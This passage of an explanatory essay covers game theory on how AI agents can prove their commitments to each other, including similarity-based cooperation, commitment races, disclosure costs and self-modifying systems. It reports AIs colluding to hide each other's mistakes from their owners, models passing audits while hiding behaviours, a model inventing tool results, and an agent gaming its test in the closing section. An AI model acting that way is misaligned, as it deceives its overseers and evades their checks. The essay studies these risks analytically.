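If half the population are constrained maximisers, r is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as being exploited. If cheats fool constrained maximisers in 20 per cent of their meetings, constrained maximisers must recognise each other in more than 60 per cent of their meetings with each other.

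The required ratio of p to q rises as cooperators become rarer. It is 5 if they make up a quarter of the population and 11 if they make up a tenth. It never falls below 2, so if p is less than twice q, cheats do better however many cooperators there are. A perfect proof of source code would make p equal to 1 and q equal to 0, and cooperators would then do better than cheats even if cooperators were very rare.

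Gauthier's formula leaves out meetings in which only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, so that one cooperates and the other defects by mistake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added this accidental exploitation and examined which values the probabilities can take. The correction makes little difference in a simple case where each agent tests its partner separately, and the test passes a constrained maximiser with probability a and a cheat with probability b. With Gauthier's payoffs, the condition becomes a/b > 1 + 1/r. So when half the population are constrained maximisers (r = 1/2), the test has to pass them more than three times as often as it passes cheats.

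Audits of AI systems can be judged by this standard. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried exposed a hidden behaviour 58 per cent of the time, so it missed 42 per cent. Even if it never made a false accusation, an honest model would be only 1/0.42, or about 2.4, times as likely to pass as one with a hidden behaviour. That ratio is too low if half the AIs are conditional cooperators, and would be enough only if more than about 72 per cent were.

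Franssen also found a deeper fault. The argument shows what one newcomer should do in a population whose members follow fixed rules. If all the agents choose their dispositions at once, none can treat r as given. If p is five times q, constrained maximisers do better than cheats when they make up more than a quarter of the population, and worse when they make up less. So no one in a population of cheats has a reason to change alone, even though everyone would gain if they all changed.

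Chiotis (2012) objects in *Morals by Convention* that Gauthier doesn't explain how anyone acquires the disposition. This objection seems less serious for AIs than for people, because a developer can try to train the disposition into a model, and an AI might replace itself with a program that has it. But a developer can also train a model to pass B's tests without having the disposition, which raises q. B's tests therefore have to meet Gauthier's condition at the time of the deal, and a ratio that B measured on last year's cheats may overstate how well the tests work on this year's.

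### Cooperating with a similar partner

B might know even less about A's disposition, only how similar it is to B's own. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) showed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that a single number measuring this similarity can be enough for cooperation. They wanted an alternative to reading code, partly because an AI that reads its partner's network has to take in something at least as large as itself.

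In one model, two principals, such as people or companies, each choose a policy for an AI that will play one prisoner's dilemma. Before it acts, each AI receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, plus random noise. In the main example, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each policy is a threshold, and the AI cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold and defects otherwise. The true difference is the gap between the two thresholds, and the noise is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

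If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the noise never exceeds 1, and both AIs always cooperate. If A's principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that A can sometimes cheat, the gap becomes 0.1. A then cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 per cent of the time, which adds 0.2 to its average payoff. But B defects whenever the noise is above 0.9, or 10 per cent of the time, which reduces A's average payoff by 0.3. A's average falls from 3 to 2.9, so its principal does better to keep the threshold at 1.

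The principals can reach this conclusion without any unusual decision theory, because changing a policy causes the reported difference to change, and the partner responds to the report. They also don't need to have the same goals, because the reported difference measures how differently the AIs decide, not how different their goals are.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem showing that, with a suitable measure of difference, AIs can sustain the same outcomes as they can by reading each other's code. A measure with only two values, 0 and 1, is enough. However, the measure in the proof is designed for the chosen outcome. It equals 0 if both principals have submitted the policies for that outcome and 1 otherwise, so whoever computes it must already know the policies in detail.

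More natural measures of similarity allow fewer outcomes, which can be an advantage. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff under certain conditions, one of which is that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. The AIs then don't have to bargain over the many unequal deals that full access to code makes possible.

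The researchers separately tested whether AIs can learn to cooperate in this way. They trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. When each network simply learned its best response to the other, at least one player ended up below −5 in each of the 26 runs. In 28 other runs, they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. In 26 of these, the networks then settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. They had cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. Learning to tell a copy from a random opponent may also be poor practice for spotting a skilled cheat.

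### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models cooperate when told how similar they are to their partner. Nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma, with similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent and ten trials at each setting. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the change somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80 per cent, but never at 100 per cent.

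The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated out of self-interest. They seldom mentioned the total benefit to both players, but often reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. If A thinks B would copy a switch to defection with probability b, then with the usual payoffs A can expect b + 5(1 − b), or 5 − 4b, from switching and 3 from cooperating. Cooperation is better if b is more than one half. Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium based on this principle and find the same threshold for their own version of the game.

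This reasoning depends on evidential decision theory. In the 2023 model, a principal's choice of policy changes the similarity score, but here the models receive a fixed score and then choose. An AI that follows causal decision theory will defect even at a score of 100 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini justified its choices with roughly this kind of reasoning. B therefore has to know how A reasons about similarity, as well as how similar the two are.

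It also matters what the score measures. The researchers told models that it came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, a difficult academic exam and random coin tosses, but the source made little difference to the models' responses. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that similarity in random sequences was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores based on coin tosses much as they did to real evidence.

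When the researchers based the scores on how far the models' actual answers agreed on moral dilemmas or personality tests, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. Almost all the cooperation disappeared when the scores measured agreement on the exam, where the models' answers differed widely. When the models rated each other by reading the other's answers and reasoning, they judged themselves very similar to their partners, even on the exam, and achieved between 40 and 80 per cent of the gains.

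These results give B as much reason for caution as for encouragement. A deceiver could answer moral dilemmas exactly as B does and still plan to cheat, and a model that cooperates because of a coin toss will cooperate with anyone who can make up a high score. Kundu and colleagues caution against relying on scores that nobody can verify. Before acting on a score, B should check who computed it, whether the tasks resembled the deal, and whether the system making the offer is the one that was tested.

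## Who gains and who loses when code is disclosed?

When A reveals something to earn B's trust, B can also use it against A. A readable program can show B what A will bid, the worst terms A would accept, where A is vulnerable and how A does its work.

### What a rival can do with a readable program

Suppose A and B are builders who send sealed bids for a contract. The lower bid wins, and the customer pays that amount. Each builder knows only its own cost, and thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, a builder bids halfway between its own cost and 100. If A's cost is 40, it bids 70. B bids more than 70 whenever its cost is above 40, so A wins 60 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of 0.6 × 30, or 18.

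If B can read A's program and the cost stored in it, B knows that A will bid 70, and can bid 69.99 whenever B's own cost is below that. A then wins only if B's cost is above 70, and A's average profit falls to 9, even though 70 is still its best bid. The customer may lose too. If B's cost is 20, it would have bid 60 without seeing A's program, but now bids almost 70.

B could have worked out A's bidding rule without reading it, so the harm comes from learning A's cost. Haggling over a price can cause the same harm. If B values a service at 10 and reads that A would accept 4, B has no reason to offer much more than 4. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies principals who, if they knew the other party's private information, would likewise set terms that party would only just accept. It finds that, in some equilibria, a party able to prove facts about itself can end up worse off than if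 it could prove nothing.

Staying silent may not protect A, because others can draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose AIs differ in reliability and each can prove how reliable it is. The most reliable do so, and partners infer that any AI that stays silent isn't among them. The next most reliable then gain by proving their reliability too, and so on, until only the least reliable have nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) notes that unravelling happens under a range of conditions, but can fail if disclosure has drawbacks of its own or if others don't know who is able to disclose. So once AIs can prove their source code, A may be under pressure to do so even if it would prefer that no AI could.

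B can also use A's weights to run its own copy of A and try millions of inputs until one makes the copy misbehave, and A might never find out. B can then put the copy to work in competition with A. If A earns 100 units a year from a skill that nobody else has, and competition from its own copies would cut this to 60, disclosure costs A 40 units a year. A zero-knowledge proof of one property avoids most of these losses, but only when that property is all B needs to know.

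### Proving first

Dai noticed in 2009 that the order of disclosure matters too. Suppose A and B have ten units to divide, and both get nothing if they can't agree. They might settle on 5 each. But A could rewrite itself to reject any division that gives it less than 9, and then prove to B that it has done so. If B treats A's program as fixed and chooses its best reply, it accepts 1 rather than get nothing.

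The trick works only if A can make B receive the proof. Dai illustrated this with two imaginary devices. A unilateral device takes a program from A and tells B whether A runs it. A consensual device takes a program from each of them and reports success to both only if the two texts match and A runs that program. B therefore has to name the program it is willing to deal with, so A can't surprise it with a greedy one. Freeman's procedure is consensual because B has to take part. Cryptographic proofs and signed reports from chips are closer to the unilateral device, because A can publish them and B would find it hard to show that it hadn't read them.

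B can also adopt a policy of refusing unfair demands. If B rejects any division that gives it less than 5, A gets nothing by demanding 9, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. B could even accept a demand for 9 half the time, because A would then average 4.5, which is still less than 5.

But once A has locked in its demand, B does better by accepting 1. One participant in the 2009 discussion suggested that an AI should choose its response to every possible situation as if it didn't yet know which one it was in. An AI that decides this way can refuse, because a policy of refusal would have discouraged the demand. Dai replied that every AI would want others to believe it decides this way, so nobody should believe it without proof. B's policy therefore protects it only if A learns of the policy before locking in a demand, which gives B a reason to hurry too.

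Kokotajlo (2019) described the resulting contest in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. An AI that cares only about consequences gives in to commitments it knows the other has made, so each AI wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. What each AI knows matters more than clock time, so two AIs that haven't yet heard from each other can both commit "first".

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 10 units. Each either locks in a demand for 9 or waits, and an AI that waits accepts whatever the other has locked in. If both wait, they get 5 each, and if both lock in 9, they get nothing. Let s be the probability that B locks in its demand. A expects 9(1 − s) from locking in and s + 5(1 − s) from waiting, so locking in is better if s is less than 80 per cent. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each locks in 80 per cent of the time, so they clash 64 per cent of the time and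 average 1.8 units each. If the locked-in demand were 6 instead, they would clash 4 per cent of the time and average 4.8. The higher demand leads to more clashes because an AI that waits risks getting only 1 unit.

Two AIs that only want to resist bullying can also clash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a case where each has committed to punishing bullies, but they use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose B has no use for more than 5 of the ten units. The Nash solution gives each AI 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If A insists on 6⅔ and B insists on 5, they demand 11⅔ units in total, and each regards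 the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo considered the objection that capable AIs would see this coming. He replied that both AIs would benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner, so they may commit before they understand the danger. People rarely make such commitments, but he pointed out that an AI could do so just by changing its code. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

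In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, considers having each AI promise to back down if the other has made an incompatible demand. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and both do so before either can verify what the other has done. Promising to back down may not solve this, because an AI known to do so would invite high demands, so each may prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

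### Enforcement without agreement

Dai wanted to replace courts and left bargaining as a separate problem. Proof of source code can enforce a 9–1 split as firmly as an equal one, but it gives the AIs no reason to choose one over the other.

Slepnev later called enforcement the easy part for AIs. He said that he and others had repeatedly failed to find a fair way to choose among outcomes that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. He thought the hardest part was distinguishing bargaining from extortion. If A and B are dividing ten units, A's demand for nine looks like bargaining if A did most of the work, but like extortion if A threatens to destroy all ten otherwise. Yet A's program might respond to B's offers in exactly the same way in both cases.

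*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents may make incompatible demands, because they start with different beliefs or take different approaches when they can't calculate everything. Researchers have proposed ways to remove private information, which is one cause of failed bargains, and to reduce the damage when bargaining fails anyway.

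### Disclosing only to those who disclose

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem of private information with two countries on the brink of war. To put numbers on their example, suppose the countries dispute a territory worth 10, and each would lose 1 by going to war, whoever wins. Country 1 proposes a split, and Country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 2 would win 70 per cent of the time if it is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, so it expects a net gain of 6 or 2 from fighting, respectively. Country 1 considers the two equally likely.

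If Country 1 offers 6, Country 2 always accepts, and Country 1 keeps 4. If Country 1 offers 2, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps 8, while a strong Country 2 fights and Country 1 gets 2 on average. Offering 2 therefore gives Country 1 an average of 5, which is more than 4, so it offers 2, and war breaks out whenever Country 2 is strong.

A strong Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors assess its army. But the inspectors would also learn the location of a weak point, which Country 1 could then attack by surprise. Without that information, Country 1 wouldn't risk the attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one. If Country 2 would lose another 3 units in the attack, disclosure would leave it with 6 − 3 = 3. That is less than the 6 it expects from war, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

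DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a program that decides what to do and what to disclose, depending on the other side's program. Country 2's program could admit inspectors only if Country 1's program would leave the weak point alone and offer 7 to a strong opponent. Country 1's program could make that offer only to a country that admits inspectors. A strong Country 2 then gets 7 instead of 6, and Country 1 gets 3 instead of 2. Country 1 learns nothing if it submits a different program.

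They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least a certain minimum. That minimum is the lowest payoff the others could hold the player to if they shared their private information only with each other. In this model, a player can stay silent but can't disclose anything false. Without verified disclosure, the players would also need an agreement that gave nobody a reason to lie, and the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this requirement can make efficient bargaining impossible.

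Each program's decision to disclose depends on the other's, which could lead to an endless regress. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with a version of Oesterheld's randomised simulation, in which a program discloses and cooperates outright with a small probability ε. A cheat can sometimes exploit this cooperation, but gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) on average, where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 10 and ε is 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.2.

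The method is hard to use in practice because B has to read A's program to learn when A would disclose a secret, and the secret may be in the same program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that A could keep its private information in a separate module. Alternatively, both AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what each program has agreed to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Both AIs have to trust the box, so they might need to build it jointly.

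Current AI systems aren't transparent enough for this. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that neural networks trained by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

### Making failed bargains less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives arm. They then face these payoffs:

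| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, each would get 1 if both made demands, because there would be no war. The other payoffs would stay the same. The countries can therefore tell their representatives not to arm, but to choose as if each country would still get −3 when both make demands. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should make the same decisions. If both make demands, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the payoffs are unchanged.

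The argument assumes only that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Neither country needs to estimate the risk of war. But each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that armed alone would get 5 and leave the other with −5. Each must also be able to verify how the other's representative values the outcomes. Otherwise, a representative who secretly knew that a clash was harmless could demand the desert every time.

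Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, reduced the need to look inside the decision maker. The players promise which real actions they will take after each possible result of a "token game". They then choose their moves in that game, for example by writing them on paper and revealing them together. The moves have no effect by themselves, and anyone can check afterwards whether the players kept their promise.

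Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments between the players. One example is based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The table shows how the token game changes the payoffs:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
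| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

The improvement is possible because Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives 8 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2. Player 2 would never choose this without compensation. But if the token result is that Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves, Player 2 can concede in return for a payment of 3 from Player 1, which leaves Player 1 with 5 and Player 2 with 3.

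In the token game, every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. No payoff falls, and the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If both dare, they draw lots and actually crash with probability 5/12, because neither would have much reason to swerve if they always avoided the crash.

The researchers tested their methods on 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes. Payments made safe improvements available substantially more often than earlier methods did. However, payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. The players may therefore face a new bargaining problem, although they can still fall back on the original game.

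Programs that read each other can also handle a clash after it arises. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method called renegotiation, in which each program bargains as it otherwise would, but if their demands are incompatible, the programs switch to an outcome that both prefer to conflict, such as the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes conditions under which each AI would choose such a program and do no worse than if it had given in completely. Under those conditions, if A and B both demand 6 of the ten units, each would get at least 4 instead of nothing.

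An AI might ask for more if conflict would do less harm. B will therefore want to know that the prospect of renegotiation didn't lead A to raise its demand. A might demand 6 whether or not B takes part in renegotiation, yet have demanded only 5 if it had known from the start that B would refuse. Some researchers think it matters that A would have made the same demand even with that knowledge, but according to the Center's agenda, the precise argument for this is still unclear. To check, B would have to know what A would have done in a situation that never occurred. B might be able to learn this from A's code, but not from A's past actions alone.

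### People and others outside the agreement

A safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties to the bargain. Suppose the two builders, A and B, with costs of 40 and 60, exchange proofs of their source code before they bid. They can agree that B will stay out, A will bid 100, and A will pay B 15. A's profit rises from 30 to 45 and B's from 0 to 15, but the customer pays 100 instead of 70. Cartels often break down because their members cheat and courts won't enforce the agreement. Customers would lose that protection if members could prove from their source code that they won't cheat.

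Some outsiders could profit from conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider Chicken without the option to concede. The players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose to dare in the token game. If both do, they swerve in reality and pay the outsider 12 each, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the players share whatever the outsider pays for it. The outsider is taking an ordinary gamble on a clash. The scheme assumes that the outsider can't influence the players, but a real investor might try to provoke a clash.

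Later agreements can harm an earlier partner too. A might promise B a factory that makes paperclips, then promise C to destroy as many paperclips as the factory makes. A would keep both promises, but the one to B would be worthless. B's agreement with A therefore has to restrict what A can promise others.

People are often outsiders even when the AIs act for them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies people who delegate decisions to machines that then deal with each other. The machines might cooperate well but serve their owners badly. For example, two AIs that both tend to avoid supervision could agree to hide each other's mistakes. If each could prove that it would stay silent, the agreement would be more stable, and their owners would be less likely to find out.

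People also can't prove how their minds make decisions, so they can't join an agreement that requires this from everyone. They can join token games more easily, because the players only have to keep promises about actions others can observe. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest enforcing those promises through reputation or courts. Two AIs that can bind each other without reputation or courts have less reason to include people in their bargain.

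## Does the proof still hold after an AI changes itself?

Suppose A has proved to B that it runs program S, which will pay B for a shipment next month. If S lets A install a new version of itself, called a successor, the proof covers A's behaviour only until the next update. It can cover A's behaviour after that only if S limits which successors A may create.

The limit has to cover every system that might come to control the resources the promise depends on, not only edits to S. Otherwise, A could leave S unchanged, build a second AI and give it A's money. S would still be running but could no longer pay.

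### Never change, ask first, or bring a proof

The simplest policy is for A never to change. B's original proof then stays valid, and B needs evidence only that S is still running. But A gives up every improvement. If its rivals become 10 per cent more productive each year, they will produce about 2.6 times as much as A after ten years. A also can't fix flaws found later, and those could harm B too. And an AI that learns can't follow the policy strictly, because its memories alter what it does. The policy suits a small part of A, such as the program that controls its bank account, better than it suits all of A.

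A could instead change only with B's consent. A sends B the new version, and A's machine installs it only if B has signed it. The signature has to cover the file's fingerprint, or A could alter the file after B approves it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running AI agents that handles human approval the same way. When a person approves a build script, the system records the fingerprint of the text that person read, so any later edit cancels the approval.

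The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) combines consent with a fixed core. It can rewrite much of its own code, but the core rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the core's files. If a change improves the agent's results by more than a set threshold, the system holds it for review. The system can also return to any earlier version.

Requiring B's consent to each update gives B a veto, which it can exploit. If an update is worth 10 units to A, B can demand almost 10 for its signature unless the two agreed on a fee in advance. B also has to understand each new version well enough to judge it. If B ceases to exist, A can never update again, but an exception for that case would give A a reason to get rid of B.

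Under the remaining policy, A may install any new version of itself that comes with a proof that the version keeps the promise. A small program on A's machine checks the proof, so B doesn't have to review the change and can't block it. Proof-carrying code already works like this for narrow rules, such as never paying without a receipt.

The drawback is that A must reject harmless changes when it can't find a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update and always reaches a decision. No gate can accept every improvement and reject every other update, because an update can contain a copy of the gate. The update runs the copy on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Gates that decide partly at random, with a limited error rate, have the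 same problem. A gate can succeed if the list of proposals is finite and each evaluation has a time limit, but it then guarantees only the score in that limited evaluation. B should prefer a gate that errs by rejecting good updates.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an AI that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs of actions, what is known about the environment, and the machine's utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine works as follows:

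1. The searcher runs many short programs that generate proofs. Each can also propose a rewrite of the machine.
2. The instructions for building a proof make it impossible to add an incorrect step.
3. The searcher looks for one target theorem: carrying out the proposed rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the machine as it is.
4. When it finds a proof of this theorem, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of it, including the searcher.

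The machine can pass over an improvement to look for a better one, because "leaving the machine as it is" includes whatever the searcher would discover later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit per step. One rewrite takes 50 steps, raises earnings to 1.2 units per step and deletes the searcher. It would yield 950 × 1.2 = 1,140 units, compared with 1,000 if the machine never changed. But if the searcher needed only another 100 steps to find a rewrite that also takes 50 steps and raises earnings to 1.5, waiting would yield 100 + 850 × 1.5 = 1,375 units. The target theorem would then be false for the first rewrite, so the machine couldn't prove it and would keep searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its axioms, its resources and its initial method of searching.

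He also acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. This would be true even with unlimited computing power, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

Requiring such a proof would rule out nearly every change to today's AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody knows how to prove which. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) uses the Gödel machine as its example of recursive self-improvement, which it calls a "currently theoretical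 vision".

Even a working Gödel machine might not keep its promise to B, because the target theorem concerns only the machine's own utility. If A values only paperclips and proves that it could make more of them without its payment program, it will remove that program. To protect B, A would also have to prove that each successor keeps the promise, even after the successor changes itself.

### Why each generation reasons in a weaker system

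In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. The most direct way to design one runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose A acts only when it finds a proof, in some logical system T, that the action keeps its promise. It wants to replace itself with a more capable successor, A₁, that follows the same rule. A can't check all of A₁'s future actions, because it would have to be as capable as A₁ to work out what they will be. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this the Vingean principle: an agent has to be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. A therefore needs a general argument:

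1. A₁ will act only if it has a proof in T that the action keeps the promise.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action A₁ takes will keep the promise.

A has to prove all of this in T, but it can't prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, T can prove "if T proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that T already proves. A would therefore need a separate proof for each thing A₁ might do, which the general argument was meant to avoid. If T could prove step 2 for every statement, that would include "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 = 1.

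A can, however, prove step 2 about a weaker system. Let PA stand for Peano arithmetic. PA+1 is PA with additional axioms which state that whatever PA proves is true, and PA+2 does the same for PA+1. Three generations could then look like this:

| Generation | System it reasons in | Successor it can approve by this argument |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | PA+2 | One that acts on proofs in PA+1 |
| **A₁** | PA+1 | One that acts on proofs in PA |
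| **A₂** | PA | Only one that uses a system weaker than PA |

A₂ may be faster and better informed than A, but it can't accept some proofs that A would. It can't even use this argument to approve an exact copy of itself.

### Ways round the obstacle

A could start with a much larger supply of systems. If it begins with PA+1,000,000, it can approve a million generations, and a short rule can generate all the extra axioms. This may be enough for a promise with an end date, since A would use only about 36,500 systems if it replaced itself every day for 100 years. But A still has to limit how many times it changes itself, and no finite supply is enough for a promise meant to last forever.

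A commenter on the tiling paper suggested letting an agent build only successors that carry the same restrictions, and recognised that this would prevent later generations from improving their logic. A would then check that A₁ contains the rule, without proving that T is trustworthy. This may be enough for B, which can reason outside T. If B believes that T proves only true statements, it can conclude that every generation will keep the promise. But A would be following a rule that it can't justify in its own system, and it might drop the rule if it were free to. B also has to recognise the rule in each new program, which could be hard if A₁ is a neural network.

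In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked whether the obstacle still matters if part of the AI remains fixed while the rest becomes very powerful. It may not matter for a narrow promise. If the payment program never changes and remains the only way to reach A's account, A can replace its planning network without trusting the new one's reasoning. But then A can't improve the payment program.

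Another approach is to replace proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues sketch several theorems for agents that reason this way. In their model, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self. The agents follow updateless decision theory, proposed by Dai. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face, so it should have less need to modify itself to make a commitment binding.

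The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses, all at once, a single plan covering every situation. The theorem assumes that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out its response to every situation in a single computation.

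An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it chooses red, although two greens would pay twice as much. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so the theorem for this case has to assume that these coordination failures don't occur.

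That theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further self-modifications. It makes an even stronger assumption that the agent can judge how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

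A real agent is often uncertain what its own program will do because it hasn't finished the necessary computation. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. Logical induction, a method published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and adjusts these probabilities so that no simple betting strategy can keep winning against them. Demski and colleagues start from this method but find two problems with it. First, the early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so an agent that acts on commitments it would have made at the start may also act arbitrarily. Second, a complete description of the agent's beliefs is longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to, so the agent can't easily reason about what it would do if its beliefs were different. Demski and colleagues propose repairs, but only conjecture that these will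 lead to a better theorem, and expect even that theorem to remain "woefully unrealistic".

B would still need more than such a theorem. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to change itself might still do so if it is indifferent, and the change could preserve its decision method but not a particular promise. Small risks also accumulate. If each update has a one in a million chance of breaking the promise, the risk is about 0.1 per cent after 1,000 updates and about 63 per cent after a million. One participant in the discussions of the obstacle argued for formal proofs on similar grounds, doubting that ordinary human reasoning could make anyone confident enough to modify a mind a billion times.

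### Replacing proof with tests

Practical systems have mostly gone the other way. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that they rely on the results of running code when proofs aren't available. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. It keeps an archive of coding agents, beginning with just one, and repeats the following steps:

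1. It selects an agent from the archive. High scores make selection more likely, and having many children (agents created directly from it) makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The selected agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent.

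The archive lets the system recover from bad changes and build on agents that seemed unpromising at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The agents never changed the weights of the language models they used, and they couldn't edit the procedure for selecting agents and maintaining the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included editing more precisely and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. They also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system hadn't used during its search, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

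In another experiment, however, an agent gamed the test. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, such as a set of software tests, and made up the results. The researchers wanted the agents to fix this. Their code added markers to the record of every real tool use, and a checker treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of imitated tool output. One line of agents made real progress, partly by removing made-up results from the text, and scored 1.67 out of 2.

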